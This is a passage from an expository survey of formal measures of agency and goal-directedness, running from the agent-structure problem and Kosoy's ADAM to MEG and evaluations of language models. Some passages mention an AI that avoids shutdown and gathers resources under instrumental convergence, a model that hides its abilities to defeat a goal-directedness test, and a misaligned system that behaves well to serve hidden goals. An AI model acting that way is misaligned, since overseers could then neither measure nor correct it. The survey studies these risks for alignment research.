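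Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has a model of the world, a way to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose between those actions. Unlike Flint, Altair separates the policy from its environment, to study the policy's structure on its own. Altair proposes running every policy in a class through many environments, discarding the policies that perform badly, and asking how much agent structure the rest must have. The environments must be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy of following the left-hand wall would always succeed without planning.

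The main obstacle is a look-up table that lists an action for every possible history. It can match any policy for a limited time and has no interesting structure. But such tables are enormous. With two possible observations at each step, there are more than a million histories after 20 steps. Altair therefore suggested limiting the length of a policy's description, so that a policy has to compress the table, perhaps by planning. If the limit is too strict, however, no good policy will fit. Altair did not yet consider the problem even a conjecture, because central terms such as "agent structure" were undefined, and thought a disproof would be as exciting as a proof.

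One suggested counterexample, from a commenter on Wentworth's post, is a pathogen that makes a whole population cough. The pathogen reliably pushes the world towards a particular state without planning anything, although one might reply that a planner could have built it.

### Theorems since 2024

A theorem in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* addresses the look-up table directly. The post models policies as machines with finitely many internal states and examines how their performance grows as the environment gets larger. A finite table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on one default action, so in the long run its performance grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes this action. A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every one-action policy must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. A finite machine can do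 this only if it contains at least two distinct loops. But a two-state machine that responds only to the last symbol of its input also has two loops, and the post describes its result as far from showing agent structure.

Other results concern the world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as n steps. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. One can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

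√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might have to pull a lever 100 times and commit in advance to a door opening either at most k times or more than k times. If the lever opens the door 30% of the time, a competent agent will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, so the switching point reveals the probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps.

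The same paper proves that nothing can be learned this way from an agent that is competent only at goals about the immediate result of its next action. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the method still worked well for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine describes, is closer to Flint's idea of robustness. It concerns agents that keep choosing well when someone changes how parts of the environment work, as in the rewired thermostat. Under certain conditions, including that the agent knows what has changed, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The thermostat keeps working when windows are open but not when it is rewired, so it does not need such a model.

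Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent can see the full state of its environment. Two 2026 papers relax this assumption, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Nayebi shows that good average performance can require memory. Suppose two equally common corridors look identical, but the door ahead is open 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. An agent that remembers how it got there can guess whether the door is open with 90% accuracy, while one that does not remember will be right only half the time. The result applies only to distinctions that the tasks test, so an agent need not remember anything that never affects its score.

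Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an optimal policy for a single goal reveals about its environment. If every environment with n states and m actions is equally likely at the start, learning the optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about which one is the actual environment. With 20 states and four actions, that is 40 bits, whereas a full description of the environment requires 1,520 separate probabilities. But writing the policy down as a table with one action per state also takes 40 bits, so the result does not distinguish an agent that plans from one that looks up its actions in a table.

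These theorems cover at most one of the three parts of Altair's hypothesis, the world model, and they show only that someone could work out a model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues state that their result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. None of the theorems shows that a successful agent must contain a representation of its values. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs, so behaviour alone may not reveal what an agent values. An agent that turns left in a maze may want what is on the left, or it may want something else and be wrong about where it is.

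## Measures that do not fix the agent's goal in advance

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives a low score to a capable agent that wants something other than reward. The maze agent that seeks red things may plan its routes perfectly, but if the reward is for reaching doors, it counts as unintelligent. Inner alignment research studies agents like this one. A score that falls whenever an agent's goal conflicts with the reward cannot show whether intelligent systems tend to be misaligned, because it treats pursuing the reward as part of being intelligent.

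Yudkowsky's measure scores each system against its own goal, but someone has to supply that goal. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure called *goal-directed intelligence*, which starts from the policy alone and measures how well some goal, combined with some set of beliefs, can explain it.

### From "optimal for some goal" to a score in bits

Kosoy begins with a simple definition, that a policy is goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function and some prior (the probabilities that the agent initially gives to different environments). Every policy meets this definition, even that of a rock, which never moves. A utility function can assign 1 to histories in which the agent does exactly what the policy prescribes, and 0 to all others. A suitable prior can also make a policy optimal. For example, never moving is optimal for an agent that believes any movement leads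 to permanent disaster, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors.

The obvious fix is to penalise complicated goals and beliefs. A utility function that rewards copying a policy has to contain the policy, so it is about as complex as the policy. An ordinary goal can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, the rules of chess and the aim of winning fit on a few pages, but describing how to play well takes far more.

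In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies:

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here C is complexity in bits, ζ₀ is a universal prior, and D is the KL divergence, used as a penalty on the agent's beliefs. The policy's score is the largest g for which this holds.

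Suppose the simplest policy that does as well as π takes 1,000 bits, the goal takes 100 and the prior takes 50. The score g is then 1,000 − 100 − 50 = 850 bits. If we instead explain π by a goal that rewards copying it, the goal takes about 1,000 bits and g is close to zero. This contrived explanation does not lower π's score, because the score comes from the best explanation available.

A policy does not score high just because it is complex. A policy that takes its actions from a list of a million coin flips takes about a million bits to describe. But a goal that only this list can achieve is usually about as long as the list, and a short program can achieve most simpler goals equally well. Kosoy expects high scores to be very rare among policies chosen at random. A policy also cannot score more than its own complexity, since it is always one of the policies that do at least as well as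 it does. If "do nothing" takes 10 bits to describe, it scores at most 10, whatever beliefs we attribute to it.

The order of the two priors in the KL divergence matters. Suppose the universal prior gives two hypotheses equal weight, and the agent gives one of them a probability of 1/1,024. The divergence is then about 4 bits. If the agent gives that hypothesis zero probability, the divergence is infinite. An explanation therefore cannot rely on the agent being certain of something that the universal prior leaves open.

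### Two ways to count complexity

Kosoy first thought that the definition would fail if C measured only the length of a program. The phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is only slightly longer than a description of U and ζ, so no optimal policy could be much more complex than its goal and beliefs. She therefore made C account for computation as well. Finding the best move in a game can take far more work than checking who has won, and the score should reflect that work.

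Her resource-bounded version treats a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states, built by a program. The policy's complexity combines the program's length, the time and memory the program needs to build the machine, and the time and memory the machine needs to choose each action. For a trained model, building the machine corresponds roughly to training. The measure weights each resource and uses the logarithms of the times. Searching through all 1,048,576 settings of a 20-bit lock therefore adds about as much complexity as writing the right setting into the program, since the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps is 20.

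Kosoy later realised that program length can work after all. If the agent's beliefs are a universal prior, the optimal policy for U and ζ has a short description, but no program can compute it because the prior is uncomputable. Computable policies can only approximate the optimum, and better approximations can require ever longer programs. This gives an unbounded version of the measure, in which C is Kolmogorov complexity. A policy that no computable policy can match, such as AIXI, has an infinite score, and Kosoy calls it perfectly goal-directed.

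In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy restates the unbounded version as the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = max [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over policies that do at least as well as π, and the maximum is over utility functions U and reference machines M. M now represents the agent's beliefs, since each machine defines its own universal prior. Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

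One objection is that powerful optimisers can have short programs. Suppose a general planning algorithm takes 500 bits, its goal takes 100, and a 20-bit expression sets how deeply it searches. Twenty bits are enough to specify a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, so the program could come extremely close to the best possible result. But its description is only 620 bits long, and its score for that goal cannot exceed 520. Anything that does worse at the same goal is also limited to 520, so the measure does not rank the weaker program above the stronger one, but it can barely distinguish between very strong optimisers.

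Kosoy accepts this and regards the unbounded version as a toy model. In the bounded version, the enormous search would add to the program's complexity and so could raise its score. Neither version is practical to calculate. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and Kosoy lists how much computation the bounded version requires as an open problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a different measure, which can involve searching a chosen class of utility functions, and provides algorithms for computing it.

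### Optimisation power with the goal deducted

For a fixed goal and prior, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power applied to the choice of a policy. The baseline is the chance that a randomly written program produces a given policy, and it halves with each extra bit of the policy's complexity. In the first example, the simplest policy that does well enough takes 1,000 bits. A random program has a roughly 2^(−1,000) chance of doing at least as well, which is 1,000 bits of optimisation power. Kosoy's measure deducts 150 bits from this for the goal and beliefs.

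The deduction quantifies Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal shorten the description of a system's behaviour. Kosoy's measure also has a baseline that does not require imagining the world without the agent.

The baseline still depends on a reference machine, but much less than universal intelligence does. Legg and Hutter's formula uses complexities as exponents, so the choice of machine can make the score depend almost entirely on any single environment, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out. Kosoy's measure only adds and subtracts complexities, so changing the machine changes g by at most a constant that is the same for every policy. If the three quantities in the example each change by at most 20 bits, the score of 850 changes by at most 60.

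But the constant may be large. Two policies that score 850 and 830 could rank in the opposite order on another machine, and a score of 40 might mean nothing. The guarantee is useful mainly for policies whose scores are very high or very far apart. Whether a score is infinite does not depend on the machine.

### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

If a policy scores highly for some goal, that goal is a natural candidate for what the agent wants. Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined goals in roughly the following sense. Suppose two explanations, each with its own goal and prior, both give a policy a high enough score. Then an agent that perfectly optimised one explanation would also do almost as well as possible under the other. If the conjecture holds, an AI that inferred the wrong one of the two goals could pursue it and still give the original agent nearly everything it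 wanted.

A reader objected that two goals might share the same optimal policy, so nobody could tell which one the agent had. Kosoy replied that the aim was to find behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which may not require identifying it. She also thought her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work. The 2023 agenda proposes the narrower conjecture that if one policy is AIXI for two utility functions, those functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. A later note in the agenda says this conjecture is false as stated. The claim that intelligence makes an agent's goal unambiguous therefore remains a hope, with no agreed formal statement.

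Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to divide it into R and p. Any reward function fits, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed policy. Without further assumptions, an AI that tries to serve the person cannot rule out a reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible amount.

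Preferring simple explanations might seem to solve this problem, but Armstrong and Mindermann identify three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as possible:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person wants only to perform each action that they in fact perform, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid every action that they perform, and is perfectly irrational.

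Each of these needs little more than a description of the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the policy. A sensible explanation has to contain more, including the size of each of the person's biases. For example, people who have just seen an irrelevant number will offer different prices for the same goods, and this effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures and even within one person. If the added detail takes 500 extra bits, a universal prior gives the sensible explanation only 2^(−500) times the weight of an absurd one.

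Even a sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in the opposite way. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is the weaker part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as an informal conjecture supported by examples, and they acknowledge that some contrived programming languages would make the sensible explanation the shortest.

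Kosoy argues against their conclusion, and her measure rules out all three absurd explanations. If the agent wants nothing, every policy does equally well, including one only a few bits long, so g is near zero. If it wants to do exactly what it does, action by action, describing the goal requires as many bits as describing the policy. If it wants the opposite of what it does, almost any short program does better, so g is at most a few bits.

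The measure can do this because it does not allow an arbitrary planner and counts only explanations in which the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, since they argue that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about rationality or values that observation alone cannot supply. Competence is one such assumption, and it is reasonable for a very capable AI but much less so for people. Kosoy's measure can represent a gambler's false beliefs about luck as part of the prior, and the bounded version allows for limited thinking time. But false beliefs and limited thinking time may not explain why a shopper's offers depend on irrelevant numbers.

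Both sides also assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. But looking inside an agent can provide evidence about its goal that even its whole policy does not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and matches a confident bet from Bob. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer could tell which goal she has by examining her reasoning, if they knew what each part of it represents.

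### Agents that are part of the physical world

All these definitions assume that someone has already identified the agent and its inputs and outputs. The physical world has no such labels, so a human's output could be muscle movements or the activity of certain neurons. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, tries to remove the assumption by treating the agent as a computation that the universe may or may not be running. The theory uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, because an agent cannot hold a complete model of a universe that contains it.

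Kosoy's 2023 agenda combines this physicalist theory with ADAM. The theory would identify which computations the universe is running, and ADAM would identify which of them are agents. An AI could then find its user, infer the user's utility function and pursue it. Kosoy thinks a measure of agency is a more natural concept within this theory than an ideal agent such as AIXI.

A difficulty for the plan is that the user's goal is likely to become unambiguous only as g approaches infinity. An agent with infinite g already behaves optimally, so an AI that shared its goal could do no better. At finite g, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy therefore wants to give the AI a definite advantage over the user, such as faster hardware.

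The physicalist theory also restricts which goals an agent can have. Its *monotonicity principle* requires that running more computations never makes things worse. For example, a selfish agent might care only about the experiences of seeing a red room and a green room. It may prefer red to green, but having both experiences must be at least as good as having either, and having neither must be the worst outcome. Under this principle, no outcome could be worse than the destruction of everything.

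Many people disagree with that, so a theory meant to infer human goals appears to exclude some of those goals. In a later review, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory, and she has since reported a solution that she says seems satisfactory. She has also continued to work on the learning theory behind the agenda, including co-writing a paper on decision-making with models that give each decision a set of probability distributions.

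### Scoring agents by what is useful for almost any goal

Another proposal avoids having to find the agent's goal by relying on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom set out alongside the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For instance, an agent that continues to exist can keep working towards its goal, and an agent that retains its present goal is more likely to achieve it.

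The proposal defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such convergent instrumental goals. A machine that makes paperclips and one that makes staples would both benefit from harnessing the energy of stars. If they do this equally well, they get the same score, even though they make different products. "Tends to" means that the score covers many environments, so an agent that follows a good strategy but is unlucky does not count as unintelligent.

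This proposal directly measures what makes a misaligned system dangerous, since an AI that is good at gaining energy and avoiding shutdown could be a threat whatever its final goal. However, it has no formula. Someone would have to choose the instrumental goals, their weights and the environments, and the phrase "useful for a wide range of goals" already implies some distribution over goals.

Instrumental aims are also not always worth pursuing. An agent usually has reason to keep its goals unchanged, but Bostrom notes that it might change them so that others will trust it to keep an agreement. A machine that stored energy and never used it would score well on a measure of stored energy without achieving anything.

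A commenter objected that instrumental goals make sense only in tasks with several steps, where an agent can gain something now and use it later. But an agent can also be intelligent in a task with only one step, such as answering a single question. On this view, pursuing instrumental goals is a consequence of intelligence in certain settings, and perhaps a way to measure it, but not a definition of it.

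The proposal's author replied that tasks with many steps generally matter more, because inventing a technology takes many steps and the main concern is AI that pursues instrumental goals. One could measure accuracy on single questions, but this would rate a system that deliberately gives wrong answers as unintelligent. The author wanted a measure that credits such a system with its ability, and suggested that one might exist for single-step tasks too.

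Kosoy's measure does this in some cases. To answer every yes-or-no question wrongly, a system has to be able to identify the right answers, so it should score about as highly as a system that always answers correctly. But if the questions ask for a number, a program that always replies "yes" is also always wrong. Deliberate failure then requires no ability, so a highly capable system whose only goal is to fail gets a low score.

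Another commenter suggested measuring how many different goals an agent could learn to achieve. The author asked whether a paperclip maximiser can steer towards a world with few paperclips. If its goal is a separate module, the rest of the system could do so if given another goal, much as Flint's builders could follow a different blueprint. If the goal is spread throughout the system, the meaning of the question is less clear. The commenter replied that a goal should count as achievable if reinforcement learning could train the agent to achieve it reliably. The score would then measure what the agent could be trained to do as well as what it can do now.

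### How the definition affects the orthogonality thesis

The proposal also reverses the usual order of analysis. One first measures the intelligence of many agents with the same design, without assuming that they have a final goal. One then compares agents that score equally and asks whether something like a goal explains the remaining differences in their behaviour. This approach may suit a mouse, whose brain may contain learned estimates of how good various situations are but no explicit final goal.

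A small example shows how a goal could emerge from such estimates. Suppose an agent can go left or right from a starting point, and then stays on that side for ever. It values being on the left at 3 and being on the right at 5. The starting point must then have a value of 5, since that is the best the agent can reach from it. The first two values can be anything, and they act as a utility function. If the value of the starting point is changed to 9, the estimates become inconsistent. In a more complicated agent, an arbitrary change like this could produce wasteful behaviour and reduce its intelligence. We therefore cannot assume that every part of an agent's motivation can vary without affecting its intelligence.

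On this definition, some goals also make an agent less intelligent. An agent that wants results immediately will neglect to gather energy, and one that wants to die as soon as possible will gather almost none. Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions of this kind. Other goals could make an agent unusually intelligent, which is a less familiar possibility. Suppose some agents believe in Newton's physics and want to build arrangements of matter that, unknown to them, are working quantum computers. They would gain a powerful tool that most agents with the same beliefs would never look for. The author concedes that the example is odd, because these agents never correct their physics, but takes it as a sign that a truly independent scale for goals may be hard to find.

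The other definitions have different implications for the orthogonality thesis. An agent with very high universal intelligence must collect reward in the most heavily weighted environments, so it cannot have a goal that consistently conflicts with collecting that reward. Kosoy's measure allows a highly intelligent agent far more goals, but it rules out very easy ones. If an agent's only goal is to output a 1 as its first action, a program of perhaps 20 bits can achieve it perfectly, so no agent can score more than 20 bits by pursuing that goal. Complicated goals are less of a problem. The bits needed to specify such a goal lower the agent's score, but any policy that achieves it will usually need to contain much of the same information, so the two effects may largely cancel.

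Bostrom's own definition allows the widest range of goals, because it concerns an agent's skill at reasoning from means to ends, whether or not its goal requires much of that skill. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain, except pain on future Tuesdays. Even if this preference is irrational, Bostrom argues, the man could be excellent at planning and so highly intelligent. But this definition has no formula, and an agent with an easy goal may never show how skilled it is.

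## Goal-directedness measured in trained models

Kosoy's definition specifies how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but nobody has a practical way to do the calculation. Since 2024, other researchers have proposed simpler measures and tested them, first on agents in small artificial worlds and later on language models.

### Predicting behaviour from a supposed goal

MacDermott and colleagues started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its actions. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

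In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. It sees where the cheese is, then moves towards it 80% of the time. Under the supposed goal, getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1.

The observer first works out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence, measured by how much cheese it gets. For each level, the observer uses the most random policy that gets that amount of cheese, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. In this example, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β represents how reliably the mouse chooses the better action, from zero for random movement to infinity for always choosing correctly.

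The second step is to find the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8 for moving towards the cheese. The third step is to compare this prediction with a random guess. The average log probability of the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, under the prediction and ln 0.5, or −0.69, under a random guess. The difference is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score zero.

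With more than one decision, the improvements add up:

MEG(π, U) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here π is the actual policy, π_β is the predicted one, d is the action taken in situation s, n is the number of available actions, and the maximum is over β. Ten decisions with two options each allow a score of up to 10 bits. A higher score on a longer task may therefore mean only that the observer had more chances to collect evidence.

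Doubling every utility halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged. Reversing the utilities also leaves the score unchanged, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores as highly as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on the score when performance is worse than random. The fitted β shows how strongly an agent favours better options, which nobody in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had offered a way to infer.

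If the goal is unknown, the observer searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. If the class includes utilities for the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Kosoy's measure avoids this by subtracting the goal's complexity from the score, whereas MEG allows the observer to restrict which variables the goal can concern, such as the agent's location. When a neural network represents the possible goals, the search may miss the best one, so the measured score is only a lower bound.

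MacDermott and colleagues tested the method in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent must cross from one end to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In the first experiment, they took policies that were optimal except for a fixed share of random moves. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, the goal-directedness score fell towards zero, whether they supplied the goal or searched for it.

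The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell because more policies could now do well by luck, but the score for an unknown goal stayed high. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one.

These experiments did not involve a language model, and the method would be hard to scale up to one. It requires running many policies in the environment, which may be intractable when the environment is large. Scoring a language model on the text it produces would also reveal little, because the text is the model's own action.

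### Blocksworld: using the abilities a model has

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might reach the cheese only 60% of the time while trying as hard as it can. An observer who assumes that it knows where the cheese is would give it a MEG of just 0.03 bits. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as:

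GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

"Achievable" means the performance expected of the model if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if it did not do the task perfectly.

The tests took place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. Each of the four main tasks combined abilities that could be tested separately.

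| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, plus building a stated arrangement |
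| Combined | Do all this without being told the heights | All five |

In the third task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the model sometimes received an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

Suppose four blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower that averages 15 cm, and the best possible tower is 17 cm. Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve from the errors it made when its only task was to estimate a height. They added these errors to the true heights, picked the two blocks that then looked tallest, and repeated this 10,000 times. If these simulated towers averaged 16.8 cm and the towers the model actually built averaged 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness score would be (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

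Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, though both seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, by a difference within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't take them, so its towers were worse than they could have been.

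The goal-directedness scores did not simply track performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a stated arrangement but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order, with some exceptions, on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This consistency is some evidence that the score reflects a general tendency of each model.

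Another possible explanation for the shortfall is that models do worse in long conversations. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models usually did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length does not fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering but did not close the gap. Telling it that its answer did not matter made its results worse.

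*GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test is already mostly saturated. Everitt and colleagues emphasised instead that most models fell short. Both descriptions fit the data, but all eight models are now well out of date, and a newer one could hardly score much higher than the best of them. Detecting a rise in goal-directedness would require tasks on which current models still fail to use their abilities.

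The method also assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks. If the model in the example had been equally careless when estimating a single height, its achievable tower height might have been calculated as 16.2 cm instead of 16.8 cm, which would have given it a perfect score of 1. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks require less persistence. This is plausible for a model that merely cuts corners, but much less safe to assume for one that is hiding what it can do.

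### Optimisation in very small transformers

An independent experiment in spring 2024 used a measure closer to Yudkowsky's optimisation power. The models were tiny transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with 18,000 to 402,000 parameters. They first learned to predict a sequence of numbers that mostly followed a fixed rule. In a second stage, the model chose every other number, and the rule supplied the next one from eight possible values. The model was rewarded when the rule's number fell in a target set of two, four or six of those values.

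The experiment measured optimisation as how much lower the entropy, or spread, of the rule's numbers was when the model responded to each sequence normally than when it could not adapt. To prevent adaptation, the experimenter inserted the model's response to one sequence into others. If all eight values are equally likely without adaptation, their entropy is 3 bits. A model that narrows them to four equally likely values reduces this to 2 bits, so it has applied 1 bit of optimisation.

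This baseline does not require imagining a world without the model, but it detects only responses that vary with the situation. A model that always gave the same number would score zero, even if that number always worked.

If a model has no preferences among the target values, or among the others, its success rate s should determine its optimisation:

s log₂(s/p) + (1 − s) log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of values in the target set, which is also the chance of success without adaptation. For s = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the result is 0.28 bits, the same as for the mouse. Most measurements were close to this prediction, and larger models succeeded more often and optimised more. Some models scored below the prediction, even though it should have been a minimum. The likely causes are measurement error and the assumption that all eight values were equally common without adaptation.

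The experiment also scored models on tasks they had not been trained for. Suppose a model has learned to produce only 0 or 4 out of eight possible values, and an observer thinks its goal is any of 0, 2, 4 and 6. The model succeeds every time, which implies 1 bit of optimisation, but it has narrowed eight values to two, which takes 2 bits. Models trained on the two-value target sometimes did better on the four-value task than models of similar size trained for it. Excess optimisation showed this difference, which would not have been visible in their success rates.

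Excess optimisation shows that a model is steering more narrowly than the supposed goal requires, but not why. The experiment also depended on a world with eight possible outcomes, a known rule and a clear line between success and failure. When the models estimated their own optimisation by predicting the sequence, those with narrower targets tended to underestimate it.

### Does goal-directedness depend on the observer?

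Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and someone else could choose a different model. In their example, a mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, and the same behaviour may fit both.

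MEG scores depend on the goal being tested. In the CliffWorld experiment, one policy looked only weakly goal-directed towards a large goal region but strongly goal-directed towards part of it. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the choice of variables also matters a great deal, and they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. But observers who agree on the environment, the variables and the possible goals should all calculate the same score, so it isn't a matter of opinion. The score depends on those choices as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine.

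Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases are less damaging to MEG. In one, a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, so moving at random works as well as any plan for getting there. MEG is zero for every policy in this case, which seems right, since the mouse's movements cannot provide evidence about whether it wants to reach the black hole. Their example with two mice is harder. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, an observer has to model each one's beliefs about the other, and the calculation can quickly become intractable. This problem matters for AI systems that work with people or with one another.

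The Blocksworld study partly avoids the problem of identifying a goal, because the prompt states it. The observer still has to decide which abilities a task requires and how to test them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might look fully goal-directed under one breakdown of a task and not under another. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for ability might help with odd cases such as a stone that "wants" cheese, but the study's formula gives a stone no score, because its achievable performance equals its random performance and the calculation divides by zero.

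In the small-transformer experiment, the measured optimisation depends on which outcomes the observer distinguishes. The model that produces only 0 or 4 shows 2 bits of optimisation if the observer records all eight values. If the observer records only whether the number was in the four-value target, the model shows 1 bit. Hitting the target already implies that much, so the measurement no longer gives evidence of a narrower goal.

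Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can settle what its goals are. Different internal mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from the networks' weights which task each had learned. This is a reason not to expect goals to have a standard signature in the weights of different networks. It is weaker evidence about a single network's activations, the temporary internal values it computes while working on a task.

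Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined those activations in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it navigated grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many apparent lapses came from errors in the model's internal map.

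Comparing the model's moves with the grid that a probe reconstructs from its activations rightly judges the agent by its own beliefs. However, a wrong move can match a wrong map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and two of them often lead towards the goal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%. Changing the activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probe read the map, did not change the model's actions. The probe may therefore have found information that the model contains but does not use in that form.

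### High and low scores as evidence of misalignment

A misaligned system can score highly for the intended goal. As long as every door is red, the maze agent that seeks doors and the one that seeks red things get the same MEG for either goal, because MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the observer has sampled. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals might also behave well because doing so serves those goals. Such a system could get a perfect Blocksworld score.

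A high goal-directedness score is not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for limited goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud. If a test counts only earnings, a model that avoids fraud may score lower because it earns less than its abilities allow.

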